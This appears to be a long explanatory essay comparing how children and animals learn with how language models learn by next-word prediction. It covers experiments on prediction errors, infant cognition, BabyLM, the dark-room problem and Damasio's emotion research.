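The psychologists Falk Huettig and Nivedita Mani argued in 2016 that prediction helps people understand language but isn't necessary for it. Many experiments encourage prediction by using unusually predictable sentences or by showing a few pictures of what might come next. An earlier experiment of theirs, described by Rabagliati and colleagues, suggests that people vary in how much they predict. Two-year-olds heard "The boy eats the big cake" while looking at pictures. Those who could say many words looked towards the cake before hearing its name, but those who could say fewer did not.

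### Learning from mistaken predictions

Children who say "mouses" eventually stop, although adults seldom correct them. Prediction could explain how. A child sees several mice, expects to hear "mouses", and hears "mice" instead. The mistake weakens one association and strengthens the other. Rabagliati and colleagues describe a model of this process that uses the Rescorla–Wagner rule, which psychologists first developed for conditioning in animals. In a simplified form, the rule is

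new strength = old strength + learning rate × (what happened − what the child expected)

Suppose the child expects "mouses" with a strength of 0.6 and "mice" with a strength of 0.4, and the learning rate is 0.1. When the child hears "mice", the outcome counts as 1 for "mice" and 0 for "mouses". Each strength moves a tenth of the way toward its outcome, so "mice" rises to 0.46 and "mouses" falls to 0.54. If the child keeps hearing "mice", the strength of "mouses" falls toward 0.

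Computer models show that learning of this kind can work. Around 1990, Jeffrey Elman trained a small network to predict the next word in sentences such as "man eat cookie". Its internal states came to distinguish rough categories of words, including nouns and different kinds of verb, though nobody had labelled them. But a child could also give up "mouses" without predicting it. According to one older theory, children assume that no two forms fill exactly the same role. A child who heard "mice" often enough would then conclude that it already fills the role of "mouses".

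Rabagliati and colleagues argue that for this kind of learning to work, children would have to predict in the middle of a sentence, using the grammar they have learned so far. They would also have to predict sounds, because a child who expects only some word for several mice will not be at all surprised to hear "mice". Ideally, they would weigh several possibilities at once.

The evidence that young children learn language by predicting is weak. After hearing "The pirate chased the", children look towards a picture of a ship before anyone mentions it. They may have understood who was chasing and predicted what came next. Alternatively, "pirate" and "chased" may each have brought a ship to mind separately, without any grammar, or the children may have picked the most suitable picture in front of them. Children who predict better also tend to know more words, but this could mean either that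 prediction helps them learn or that knowing more words helps them predict. Rabagliati and colleagues concluded that nobody had yet shown that children learn language this way. They suggested following children over time to see whether good predictors learn faster than other children who start with the same command of the language.

Fazekas, Jessop and colleagues (2020), in *Do children learn from their prediction mistakes?*, tested more directly whether surprise changes how children speak. English has two ways to describe giving something to someone:

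- The student gave the teacher the report.
- The student gave the report to the teacher.

People usually use "give" in the first pattern and "bring" in the second, so "The boy brings the girl the present" is correct but slightly surprising. In the experiment, 72 children aged five and six and 72 adults first described short cartoons in their own words. They then took turns with an experimenter, who used both patterns equally often. For half of the participants, the experimenter always used each pattern with verbs that usually take the other. For the other half, the experimenter always used each pattern with its usual verbs. Finally, the participants described more cartoons by themselves.

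If people learn from prediction errors, they should shift towards whichever pattern they had heard with the surprising verbs. Everyone heard both patterns the same number of times, so repetition alone couldn't cause this shift. Fazekas and colleagues found it when they analysed children and adults together, as they had planned before collecting the data, but it wasn't statistically significant in either group separately.

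They then left out 14 children and 21 adults who had used only one of the patterns at the start and so could shift in only one direction. Among the rest, the children shifted by about 8 percentage points and the adults by about 3. The children's shift was now significant (p = 0.037), but the researchers hadn't planned this analysis in advance. According to the theory, the lasting change builds up from small ones, so each surprising sentence should have made a participant more likely to use the same pattern immediately afterwards. The children showed no sign of this.

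This is some evidence, though not strong, that surprise can affect children's grammar. Moreover, the children already knew both patterns and changed only how often they used them.

The evidence is even weaker for learning new words. Gambi, Lelonkiewicz and Crepaldi (2024), in *Do Children (and Adults) Benefit From a Prediction Error Boost*, tested 107 children aged five to ten. If errors drive learning, a new word should be easier to remember when it contradicts a strong expectation than when it contradicts a weak one. They found little evidence of this effect and failed to reproduce an earlier finding of it in adults. They suggest that children's memory for single events may be too immature to benefit, and that adults' results depend partly on how they try to memorise the words.

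Learning from errors has better support in some other settings. Adults who have learned to expect a particular face with a particular scene remember a new face better if their expectation was strong. *What is the next structure?* (2023) reports that people learning a second language picked up its grammar better when they had to guess which sentence pattern would come next. But deliberate guessing may also make people pay more attention, and ordinary listeners aren't asked to guess. Infants are especially interested in events that surprise them, which is also consistent with learning from errors.

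Kray (2024) points out in *The role of prediction error in the development of language learning* that most theories of prediction in language come from experiments on young adults. Small children have much less experience to predict from, so a mechanism that works well for adults may contribute little when children need it most.

### Whether prediction is the main way people learn

If people learned language chiefly by predicting the next word, one might expect the models that predict best to resemble people most. Researchers can check this with reading times, because people read expected words faster than unexpected ones. A word's surprisal, which is a model's loss on that word, measures how unexpected it is. Schrimpf and colleagues found that models that predicted the next word better also matched people's reading times better.

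Among larger models, the relationship reverses. In 2023, Byung-Doh Oh and William Schuler compared models of different sizes from several families, including GPT-2. The larger models predicted text better, but their surprisal was a worse predictor of how long people spent on each word. One reason is that large models are trained on so much text that they may give a rare surname a probability of 1/2 where a typical reader would give it 1/1,000. The surname's surprisal is then 1 bit for the model and about 10 bits for the reader, so the model's surprisal underestimates how much the reader slows down.

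This shows that today's models don't predict as people do, but it doesn't show how people learn. Someone who learned entirely by predicting, but from far less text, would also be surprised by rare names. Oh and Schuler reported in another paper that year that models match reading times best after training on about two billion tokens, and further training makes the match worse. The mismatch may therefore come largely from how much text the models were trained on.

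None of this evidence measures how much of a person's knowledge comes from prediction. The brain recordings and reading times come from people who already know the language, and the experiments with children look for small changes over a single session. Antonello says how the brain learns is perhaps the most important open question in neuroscience, and asks for experiments that intervene in learning instead of looking for correlations. Predictive coding might be right about perception but explain only part of learning. Some of its supporters also apply it to motivation, and they have to explain why a creature that wants to avoid surprise doesn't stay in a dark room.

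Even in theories where children learn grammar by predicting words, they learn from more than words. Rabagliati and colleagues describe a model by Chang, Dell and Bock that predicts the next word from both the words so far and the event being described. A child who hears "The boy is eating the" may be watching a boy eat cake, and so know who is doing what before the sentence ends. With this extra information, the model learned more abstract grammar than Elman's network, which received only words. A language model in pretraining also receives only text, though vastly more of it than Elman's network did.

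## What infants bring and do that a text predictor does not

Children learn to talk from far fewer words than a language model receives. In *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (2023), the psychologist Michael Frank estimated that a child hears 100,000 to 1 million words a month, or 6 to 60 million by the age of five. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) lists two other estimates for the same age, 15 to 55 million and 10 to 35 million. Even a 20-year-old who has read two or three books a week for years may have reached only about 400 million words.

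GPT-3 trained on about 500 billion tokens, and later models have used far more. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek pretrained its V4-Pro model on 33 trillion. If each token counts as a word, that is 550,000 times the 60 million words a five-year-old in a talkative home has heard, and 5.5 million times the 6 million heard in a quiet home. Many tokens are only parts of words, so the true ratios are somewhat lower.

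Children also take in much more than words. LeCun has estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and that the optic nerves carry about 2 million bytes a second. That makes about 10¹⁴ bytes, roughly the size of 33 trillion tokens at four bytes each, which would close the gap with a language model's training data. But one moment of vision is usually almost the same as the next, so the byte count exaggerates how much there is to learn. Children born blind also learn to speak without trillions of words, so sight can't be the main reason that so little language is enough.

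### Learning faster with age

Children may need fewer words partly because they get better at learning them. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, analysed parents' reports of which words 1,841 children could say between the ages of 8 and 36 months. The children were learning English, Norwegian or Japanese. In simplified form, the model that fitted best is

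odds that a child says a word = constant × ageᵏ

The constant depends on the child and the word. If children hear words at a steady rate and every hour of listening is equally useful, k is 1. Frank's estimates of k ranged from 10.6 to 13.3. If a child has a 5 per cent chance of saying a word at 18 months, the chance at 24 months is 7 per cent with a k of 1 and 53 per cent with a k of 10.6.

Frank also trained small GPT-2 models on up to 24 million words from recordings of children's conversations, about as many as a three-year-old has heard. For these models, k stayed close to 1. The comparison isn't exact, because the children had to say a word while the models only had to predict it, and some of the children's acceleration may come from learning to pronounce words. Children's memory and processing speed also improve as they grow. But children also use what they already know, and can often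 work out the one unfamiliar word in a sentence if they understand the rest. These models showed no comparable gain.

### What evolution may have supplied

In the November 2025 interview with Patel, Sutskever said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He said that a 15-year-old has received a tiny fraction of a model's data and knows much less, but knows it more deeply and doesn't make the mistakes that models make.

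A common reply is that evolution did part of the learning in advance. Sutskever accepted this for sight, hearing and movement. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours, but their eyesight was already good enough at age five. Sutskever doubted that evolution also explains how people learn language, and doubted it even more for mathematics and programming, because these skills are too recent for evolution to have prepared people for them. He argued that if people learn them quickly and reliably, they probably just have a better way of learning.

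The argument is strongest for programming, which no distant ancestor did, and weaker for language, which is much older. Noam Chomsky argued that children must be born with constraints on which grammars they consider, because the sentences they hear fit infinitely many. Even programming may draw on older abilities, such as planning a series of steps.

But the human genome has about 3 billion letters, each worth at most 2 bits, so it holds less than 800 megabytes, which is too little to store anything like a training set. Whatever evolution supplies must be compact, such as a few starting assumptions or a better learning method. Sutskever's explanation and the one he was arguing against may therefore overlap.

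### Expectations about objects

Knowledge of objects is a good candidate for a built-in assumption. In 1983, Philip Kellman and Elizabeth Spelke showed four-month-olds a rod that moved from side to side behind a block, which hid its middle. Once the infants had lost interest, the experimenters took the block away and showed them either a whole rod or two short pieces with a gap between them. The infants looked longer at the two pieces, as though they had expected a single rod. They didn't show this preference if the rod had stayed still behind the block, so they seem to have seen the two ends as one object because the ends moved together.

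In 1985, Renée Baillargeon, Spelke and Stanley Wasserman tested whether infants expect a hidden object to still exist. Five-month-olds watched a screen swing back and forth through half a circle, like a drawbridge, until they lost interest. The experimenters then placed a box behind it. In one event, the screen rose, hid the box and stopped where the box would block it. In the other, it swung through the whole half-circle, as though the box had vanished. The infants looked longer at the second event, although they had already lost interest in that movement.

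Infants might simply prefer to watch more movement. In 1999, Susan Rivera and colleagues left out the first phase and found that infants looked longer at the full swing whether or not there was a box in the way. V-JEPA 2 failed the same kind of control with the platform and the gap. Psychologists have found similar expectations with many other events, so the general conclusion doesn't depend on the drawbridge. But a long look doesn't always mean that an infant has noticed something impossible.

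These experiments also don't show that the expectations are innate. When Alan Slater and colleagues repeated the rod experiment with newborns in 1990, the newborns looked longer at the whole rod, which suggests that they had seen two pieces. By four months, an infant has had perhaps a thousand hours in which to learn. The evidence of innate knowledge is stronger in chickens. In 2011, Cinzia Chiandetti and Giorgio Vallortigara raised newly hatched chicks with one object as their only companion. When it disappeared, the chicks looked for it behind a screen that could have hidden it rather than one that couldn't. A language model's weights start out random, so it has no such expectations before training.

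### Surprise and exploration

Aimee Stahl and Lisa Feigenson (2015) tested what infants do after a surprise, in experiments with 110 eleven-month-olds. Some saw a ball roll down a ramp and stop at a wall. Others saw it apparently pass through the wall. The experimenters then showed the infants that the ball made a noise. Infants who had seen the impossible event learned to connect the noise with the ball, while the others showed no sign of learning this. The surprise didn't help them learn about a different toy.

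When the infants could play, those who had seen an object do something impossible spent more time with it than with a new toy. They also handled it in a way that suited what they had seen. They tended to bang an object that had seemed to pass through a wall and to drop one that had seemed to float. Jasmin Perez and Feigenson later found that infants did not explore such an object more if they had seen an explanation for the event.

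A language model in pretraining also learns more from tokens to which it assigned low probability, but its prediction errors don't affect which text it gets next. An infant can stop and collect more data about the thing it failed to predict, by acting and observing the results.

### Walking and being carried

Richard Held and Alan Hein (1963) tried to separate the effects of moving and seeing. They used ten pairs of kittens, most of which had lived in darkness until they were old enough to walk well. Each pair then spent three hours a day in a striped drum. One kitten walked in a harness, while the other sat in a basket at the opposite end of a beam. The beam and its linkages transferred the first kitten's movements to the basket, so both kittens saw nearly the same things.

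Unlike the kittens that had been carried, the kittens that had walked put out their paws when lowered towards a surface, blinked when something approached, and avoided a glass floor with a drop beneath it. A predictor trained on video without actions is in a similar position to the carried kittens.

However, the carried kittens behaved normally after two days of moving freely in a lit room. They may have seen depth all along without having learned to connect it with their paw movements. In 1988, Richard Walk and colleagues reported that kittens prevented from walking could still learn to judge depth if they had interesting moving objects to watch. The researchers concluded that attention mattered more than walking.

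Research suggests that movement affects how infants respond to what they see. In 2013, Audun Dahl and colleagues randomly assigned some infants who couldn't yet crawl to practise driving a small motorised cart. Afterwards, these infants' hearts beat faster when an experimenter lowered them towards an apparent drop, while untrained infants' hearts did not. Moving seems to teach animals how to respond to a drop, but it is less clear that it teaches them to see one.

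### A live tutor and a recording

Hearing speech is not always enough for infants to learn from it. In a study by Patricia Kuhl, Feng-Ming Tsao and Huei-Mei Liu (2003), nine-month-old American infants spent 12 sessions, about five hours in all, with Mandarin speakers who read to them and played with toys. Afterwards, the infants could distinguish two Mandarin sounds absent from English about as well as infants in Taiwan could. Other infants, who watched the same speakers present the same material on video or heard only the audio, did no better than infants who had heard only English.

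The recordings contained the information the infants needed, and a computer could have learned the distinction from it. One simple explanation is attention, because the infants watched the live speakers more closely. In 2018, Sarah Roseberry Lytle and colleagues found that infants could learn foreign sounds from video if they started the clips themselves by touching a screen and had another infant with them. Pretraining adjusts a model on every token, so the model doesn't need a social setting to learn from its data.

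A live partner can also respond to what a child does. In a 2014 experiment, toddlers learned new verbs from a person on a live video call but not from a recording of someone talking to another child. A parent can say "dog" while the child is looking at one, which settles what the word refers to. In pretraining, a language model receives text that people wrote for other readers.

### Whether infants imitate

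In *Father of RL thinks LLMs are a dead end*, Sutton and Patel disagreed about whether children start by imitating. Patel thought they do, first by trying to shape their mouths as their mothers do, then by repeating words, and later by copying skills such as hunting. Sutton answered that infants in their first six months just try things, such as waving their hands, without an example to follow. They may want to make a sound they have heard, but nobody shows them which muscles to use. He added that animals have basic learning processes for prediction and for trial and error, but none for imitation.

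Patel replied with the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's argument that hunting seals in the Arctic involves too many steps, from finding the seal to preparing the meat safely, for anyone to work out alone. Each generation has to copy its elders and perhaps improve a detail. Sutton agreed, but considered this a small addition to the learning that people share with other animals. He said that anyone who understood a squirrel would be most of the way to understanding human intelligence.

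Evidence from the first weeks of life is closer to Sutton's view. In 1977, Andrew Meltzoff and Keith Moore reported that infants two to three weeks old copied adults who stuck out their tongues or opened their mouths. But in 2016, Janine Oostenbroek and colleagues tested 106 infants four times between the ages of one and nine weeks. The infants were just as likely to stick out their tongues after seeing other gestures, and they showed no reliable imitation of any gesture tested. Some researchers still defend the original finding.

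Older infants clearly do imitate. In 1988, Meltzoff showed 14-month-olds an adult switching on a light box with the forehead. A week later, two-thirds of them did the same, while no infants who hadn't seen the action did it. In 2002, György Gergely and colleagues found that infants copied this action much less often if the adult had been holding a blanket with both hands. Most of these infants used their hands instead, possibly because they understood that the adult had needed to use the forehead, though other psychologists have proposed simpler explanations.

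Young zebra finches also learn by imitation. A finch memorises an adult's song, then practises for weeks until its own song matches. The adult provides the sound to aim for, but the finch has to discover by trial and error how to produce it. Sutton is therefore right that nobody supplies the muscle commands, but wrong to conclude that there is no imitation. A language model gets more help than the finch in pretraining, because the training text contains the exact outputs it has to produce.

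The psychologist Alison Gopnik similarly distinguishes transmitting knowledge from discovering it. In a 2023 paper with Eunice Yiu and Eliza Kosoy, she compared language models to writing, printing and libraries, which pass on what people have already found out. Children learn this way too, but they also discover new things by testing their ideas against the world. In one of the paper's tests, participants chose a ruler, a teapot or a stove to draw a circle without a compass. The ruler is more closely associated with a compass, but only the teapot has a round base to trace. Children aged three to seven usually chose the teapot, and more often than the language models of the time did.

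That test is weak evidence of a general limit, because it describes the problem in words and a later model may well solve it. An AI system has since made a real discovery, the Navier–Stokes proof, but it had more than prediction to draw on, so its success is compatible with Gopnik's view. Henrich's seal hunters show how much people can achieve through transmission, but the first person to find a safe way to prepare the meat couldn't have copied it from anyone.

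### Training models on what children see and hear

In 2024, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues at New York University tested how much a network can learn from one child's experience. They used 61 hours of video, about 1 per cent of the child's waking life, from a camera the child wore at times between the ages of 6 and 25 months. They paired 600,000 frames with 37,500 transcribed utterances and trained the network to give similar encodings to a frame and the words spoken at that moment, and different encodings to mismatched pairs. This task is more like matching sentences to pictures than predicting the next word.

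The researchers then gave the network a word such as "ball" and four frames from the child's video. It chose the right frame 62 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent by chance. CLIP, a network trained on 400 million pictures with text from the internet, scored 67 per cent. The network trained on the child's video scored only 35 per cent on pictures of unfamiliar objects against a plain background.

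This shows that a general learning method can learn to connect some words to things from a small part of one child's life, without built-in knowledge of what words mean. But the tests mainly covered names of objects, and the network received neat transcripts, whereas a child has to find the words in a stream of sound. By the age at which the recordings ended, a typical child can also combine words into short sentences.

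### Language models on a child's budget

BabyLM is a yearly competition to train the best language model on no more than 10 million or 100 million words. Since 2025, its rules have also limited training to about ten passes through the text. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some of the models trained on 100 million words came close to a 70-billion-weight Llama model on a grammar test, which checks whether a model gives a correct sentence a higher probability than a nearly identical incorrect one. Learning grammar therefore seems to take much less text than developers usually use.

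Other abilities have been harder to obtain. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared ten leading entries in the 10-million-word competition as of September 2026. The table shows their scores in per cent. The chance score for object tracking assumes five possible answers, as in the 2025 competition.

| Test | Lowest and highest score | Guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the grammatical sentence | 67–73 | 50 |
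| Tracking objects as they move | 17–29 | 20 |
| Everyday physical common sense | 36–41 | 37.5 |

Models of this size also can't reliably learn a task from a few examples in the prompt. Charpentier and colleagues cite evidence that the circuits needed to do so form only after training on 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. Yet Frank points out that even children who have heard relatively little language can learn the rules of a new board game at school.

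Adding pictures or a teacher hasn't closed the gap. The 2025 competition had a section for models that also learned from pictures, but its only entry did worse than the organisers' own models. In another section, models could learn from a larger language model's responses, and they generally did worse than models trained on 100 million words of ordinary text. These results are weak evidence about the value of seeing and talking to people, because captioned pictures and a language model's responses are poor substitutes for a parent in the same room.

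The competition is also an imperfect test of whether prediction works on a child's data. In *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) note that only about 10 per cent of the 2024 winner's training text was speech to children, and that one of the 2025 winners used none. Many of the best models also learned partly or entirely by filling in hidden words, using the words on both sides. Bazin and colleagues found that more realistic text had mixed effects on grammar scores, and that models trained on it generally did worse than people.

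In *Baby Scale*, Feng, Tan and Frank (2026) trained language models on what children heard, using transcripts from BabyView, a collection of videos from cameras worn by young children at home. A GPT-2 model trained on 2.8 million tokens from 20 English-speaking families chose the grammatical sentence 67 per cent of the time, while models trained on a single family's transcripts averaged 55 per cent. On a test of basic knowledge about the physical and social world, the 20-family model scored 50 per cent, the same as guessing.

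Some of what was missing may have been present around the child but never put into words, since people seldom explain to a toddler that cups fall. The transcripts are also incomplete. *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026) uses a larger BabyView collection of 4.67 million words, but warns that even this is much less than a child hears. It also warns that GPT-2 isn't a good model of how children learn.

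### Predicting a child's view

The videos themselves have proved more useful for learning about objects. Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, trained a network on 868 hours of BabyView video from 34 children, equivalent to about three months of waking life. The network receives one complete frame and a random tenth of another frame from less than half a second later. It is trained to fill in the rest of the second frame by reducing the squared error in the pixels. The first frame shows what everything looks like, so the fragments of the second mainly indicate what has moved.

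After training the network, the researchers got answers from it by changing its input. To find the outline of a cup, for example, they shifted a small patch of the cup and checked which other pixels the network predicted would move with it. To judge depth, they gave the network views from two side-by-side cameras and compared how far each point appeared to shift, because nearer things shift more. They called this a "zero-shot" method because the network received no labelled examples of either task.

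The network correctly judged which of two points was further away more than 90 per cent of the time. It outlined objects about as well as some systems trained on human-labelled images, though not as well as the best one. It did almost perfectly on most of a set of tests of short physical events, such as a hand pulling away the object that supports another. A version trained on 132 hours of video from a single child did about as well on most tasks, even when it received each clip only once, in order of the child's age.

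The physics test was fairly easy, because the network was given the hand's final position and a prediction passed if it was closer to the real later frame than the earlier frame was. But the results for depth and outlines are good evidence that a network can learn a great deal by prediction from a child's own view. The network never controlled the camera, so it learned passively, like the carried kittens in Held and Hein's experiment. Its success supports the critics who said that an animal can learn to see depth without moving itself. Still, the children had chosen where to look and what to pick up, so the network benefited from their exploration.

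The design of the task mattered as well as the data. When Aw and colleagues hid equal shares of both frames, the network did much worse. A version of V-JEPA 2 trained on the same children's videos fell short on physical events that the original handled almost perfectly. The researchers also had to devise the procedures for finding outlines and depth. They suggest that evolution may have built similar procedures into the brain, leaving the rest to be learned from experience. A few inborn procedures like these could let a child learn much more from limited data.

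The network can't yet do what the drawbridge experiment tested in five-month-olds. It compares only two frames at a time, so it can't remember a box that has been out of sight for several seconds. When several outcomes are possible, it predicts a blurred average of them. It also hasn't learned the name of anything in the frames.

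## Whether learning needs needs: hunger, feeling and goals

The children who wore the BabyView cameras often looked at things because they wanted them, such as a cup when they were thirsty, but the network trained on their videos had no needs. Some scientists think such a learner lacks the reason animals model the world. An animal must keep its temperature, blood sugar and much else within narrow limits, a process biologists call homeostasis, or it dies. Its needs therefore determine what is worth knowing. A bird that eats berries benefits from knowing their colour, but not from knowing how many leaves are on the bush.

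Engineers often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals. Man and Damasio (2019), in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, object that this leaves open whose goals they are. They argue that an agent in an unpredictable world should have the goal of preserving itself, as living things do. On their account, feelings such as hunger and pain express the state of an animal's body and help regulate its behavior. They propose building robots out of soft materials and designing them to maintain their own condition in a similar way.

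In *Generating meaning*, Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues (2024) compare brains with systems that generate text and images. Both use generative models, which can produce the kind of data they have learned from. But an animal's model has to predict and control the sensations its actions produce, so every action tests the model. Pezzulo and colleagues consider this testing essential to genuine understanding, and call the models in today's generative AI passive. The article's highlights, which Bownds (2024) reprints in *Comparing how generative AI and living organisms generate meaning suggests future direction*, add that purposeful interaction gives organisms a "sense of mattering" that their later knowledge builds on.

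This argument claims both that a learner should act and that something should be at stake for it. A robot arm that pushes blocks at random tests its predictions with every push, but it needs nothing. So evidence that acting helps a learner isn't evidence that having needs helps it.

### The dark room

According to the most ambitious form of predictive processing, everything the brain does serves to reduce prediction error, so needs have no separate role. Critics reply that a creature with only this aim could go into a dark, silent room and stay there, because nothing there would surprise it.

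Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012), in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*, discuss this objection as a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher. The physicist, Karl Friston, answers that surprise depends on what the creature expects:

surprise = −log₂ P(sensation | model)

This is the formula for a language model's loss on a token, applied to the senses. Suppose a creature's model gives a probability of 1/1,000 to finding itself in darkness and silence. Each moment in the dark, silent room then has a loss of about 10 bits. On a busy street where eight things might happen, each with a probability of about 1/8, the loss is only 3 bits per moment, although the street is much less predictable than the room. The creature will therefore leave the room, whereas an animal that evolved in caves will stay because it expects darkness.

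The "model" here includes the creature's body and whatever evolution has built into it. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* gives an aversion to low blood sugar or dehydration as an example of a built-in expectation. A hungry animal is surprised, in this technical sense, and can reduce the surprise by eating.

Christopher Thornton, the information theorist, objects that the principle then predicts very little. He imagines several robots filming a football match, all of which minimise surprise. An elephant on the pitch appears as a patch of pink in the corner of the picture. A robot that expects only patches of colour does nothing, while one that knows about football and elephants flees. Until someone specifies what a robot expects, the principle is compatible with either reaction. Friston replies that evolution selects the expectations that suit a creature's surroundings.

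In *The Dark Room Problem*, Sun and Firestone (2020) point out that hunger is easy to predict. They quote the philosopher Colin Klein, who says that someone lying in a dark room could foresee getting hungrier and hungrier and then dying. A wrong prediction also doesn't have to lead to action. A thirsty person who predicts drinking but isn't drinking can remove the error by fetching water or by dropping the prediction, which is often easier. The theory therefore needs some predictions that evidence can't change. But people who are fasting, or who learn that the water is unsafe, do change their predictions about whether they will drink.

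Sun and Firestone compare the theory with behaviourism, which explained actions by reward. When Noam Chomsky pointed out that people talk to themselves although nobody rewards them for it, B. F. Skinner answered that they reward themselves. This kind of explanation fits any behaviour. The claim that people leave dark rooms because they predict that they will leave seems to have the same fault.

Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark (2020), in *Controlled Optimism*, answer that predictions differ in precision, meaning the confidence the brain gives them. An animal predicts adequate blood sugar so confidently that it keeps making this prediction through a famine, and so keeps looking for food. In a hunger striker, a social or political expectation temporarily has higher precision than the bodily one. Van de Cruys and colleagues call the confident predictions optimistic. Sun and Firestone reply in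 a second letter, *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, that an outcome counts as optimistic only if the person wants it, so the account still relies on desire. They also note that people try to defeat some of their predictions. Someone who expects to drink too much at a party may ask friends to intervene, whereas a prediction that fulfilled itself would make them drink more.

Sun and Firestone have the stronger argument about the word "prediction". An expectation that persists against the evidence and makes an animal change the world to match it functions as a desire. Friston and his co-authors may still be right that brains handle predictions and desires in similar ways. But the theory then no longer supports the claim that a living creature needs only ordinary prediction, which gives way to evidence.

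Another reply relies on curiosity instead of bodily needs. In *Curious Inferences* (2020), Seth, Millidge and colleagues argue that an agent that wants to reduce its errors over a long period should accept some surprise now to learn more about the world. Suppose the agent thinks food is equally likely to be behind either of two doors. By opening one, it learns where the food is and gains 1 bit of information. It gains none by sitting in the dark or by watching static that it already knows is random. Sun and Firestone doubt that this explains why people reread a favourite poem, but it gives even a learner that is never hungry a reason to explore.

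### A learner that cannot leave the room

A language model in pretraining can't escape in either of these ways. It has no influence on which text comes next, so it can reduce its loss only by changing its predictions. If the training text were one word repeated forever, the model's loss would soon fall to zero, and nothing in its objective would penalize staying there.

The same restriction also prevents the model from lowering its loss by choosing easy text, so it has to get better at predicting whatever its developers supply. A model trained to reduce its loss on text that it wrote itself could reach zero by writing "the" over and over and predicting "the" with certainty. V-JEPA needs its safeguard against collapse for a similar reason, since it helps to produce its own targets.

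A model can be pretrained without having needs because people have already selected its data. They wrote about what mattered to them, and developers decided which of that writing to use. A learner that collects its own data must have some basis for choosing what to collect, such as hunger, curiosity or a reward set by a programmer.

### Sutton on goals

Richard Sutton makes a related objection in the September 2025 interview with Patel. He uses the computer scientist John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. When Patel suggested that a language model's goal is next-token prediction, Sutton answered, "That's not a goal. It doesn't change the world." The model's predictions don't affect which tokens arrive. Sutton added that without a goal, no output is better than another, so there is no truth for the model's supposed knowledge to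 be about.

Patel replied that later training does give models goals. His example was a model that earned a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which seems to have had the goal of solving the problems. Sutton accepted that a system can have the goal of finding a proof, but he thought mathematics was a special case. A mathematician can work out consequences by computation, but the consequences of actions in the physical world have to be learned from experience.

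Sutton is right that pretraining has no goal in his sense, but it does have a standard of right and wrong, because each prediction is scored against the token that actually comes next. In the same interview, he said that someone learning a model of the world predicts what will happen and then sees what does happen, which provides a truth to check against. He did not say that this requires a reward. By his own account, then, a learner needs a goal to decide what to do but may not need one to learn what leads to what. His stronger objection, that text mostly records what people said, is about the data rather than the lack of a goal.

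A system trained only to predict can also pursue a goal later. The transformer that Lampinen and colleagues trained to predict an expert's actions later ran its own experiments to maximize a chosen quantity. The goal came from the expert and the researchers, so Man and Damasio could still ask whose goal it was, but the answer wouldn't change what the network had learned.

### The patient who could not decide

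Sutskever suggested that feelings might do something prediction can't easily replace. In the November 2025 interview with Patel, he recalled reading about a man who had lost his emotions after a stroke or an accident. The man was still articulate and did well on tests, but he took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions.

Sutskever compared emotions to a value function, which lets a chess player who loses a piece know long before the game ends that something went wrong. He suggested that evolution built emotions into the human value function. Because they are simple, they work in a very wide range of situations, though hunger guides people badly where food is plentiful. He thought it possible, but not obvious, that a model could get something equivalent from pretraining. He also said that a system without a value function can do anything it could do with one, only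 more slowly.

He didn't name the patient, but the story closely resembles a case that Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio published in 1985. Surgeons had removed a tumour and some surrounding tissue from the front of an accountant's brain. His intelligence scores remained high, but he lost his jobs, went bankrupt in a business venture and divorced twice, and he could spend hours comparing restaurants without choosing one. Damasio later wrote about what appears to be the same man, whom he called Elliot, in *Descartes' Error* (1994). Elliot told Damasio that subjects that had once moved him no longer did.

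Damasio concluded that bodily feelings normally mark some options as bad before a person has thought them through. To test this, his group used a card game with four decks. Two decks pay $100 a card but lose money overall because of occasional large penalties. The other two pay $50 a card and make money overall. Healthy players gradually moved to the profitable decks, and their palms began to sweat before they chose from a bad one. Patients with damage like Elliot's kept choosing the bad decks, and their palms didn't sweat beforehand.

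Other researchers have challenged both parts of this interpretation. In 2004, Tiago Maia and James McClelland questioned healthy players more carefully and found that those who played well usually already knew which decks were better, so they may not have needed a bodily hint. In 2005, Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah pointed out that the bad decks look better at first, so players have to abandon an early preference. When they reordered the cards so that the losses came early, patients with this kind of damage played as well as healthy people. The patients' difficulty may have been in dropping that preference, whether or not emotion was involved. The same part of the brain also seems to help people compare options, so studying these patients can't isolate the effect of losing feelings. Patients like Elliot also still reacted to a sudden loud noise, so it is too strong to say they had no emotion.

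In 1991, Jeffrey Saver and Damasio tested the accountant's social knowledge by asking him to foresee the consequences of actions and think of ways to solve problems between people. He did at least as well as healthy people. This is the most useful finding for the question of world models, because it shows that he still had an explanatory model of social life, although he could no longer use it to manage his own life.

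However, he had learned most of what he knew before the operation. In 1999, Steven Anderson and colleagues described two young adults who had suffered similar damage before they were 16 months old. Both behaved even worse than patients injured as adults and, unlike those patients, did poorly on tests of social and moral reasoning. This suggests that whatever the damage removed matters more for acquiring such knowledge than for keeping it. But two patients are very few, and children who constantly get into trouble also have different experiences to learn from.

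### Whether needs shape what is learned

Animals can learn the layout of a place without any reward. In 1930, Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik put hungry rats in a maze once a day. Some always found food at the end, while others found none for the first ten days and made many wrong turns. When food appeared on the eleventh day, the second group made about as few errors the next day as the rats that had always found food. They had evidently learned the maze already, and the food gave them a reason to use what they knew. Critics suggested that being taken out of the maze was a small reward, but that could hardly explain such a sudden improvement.

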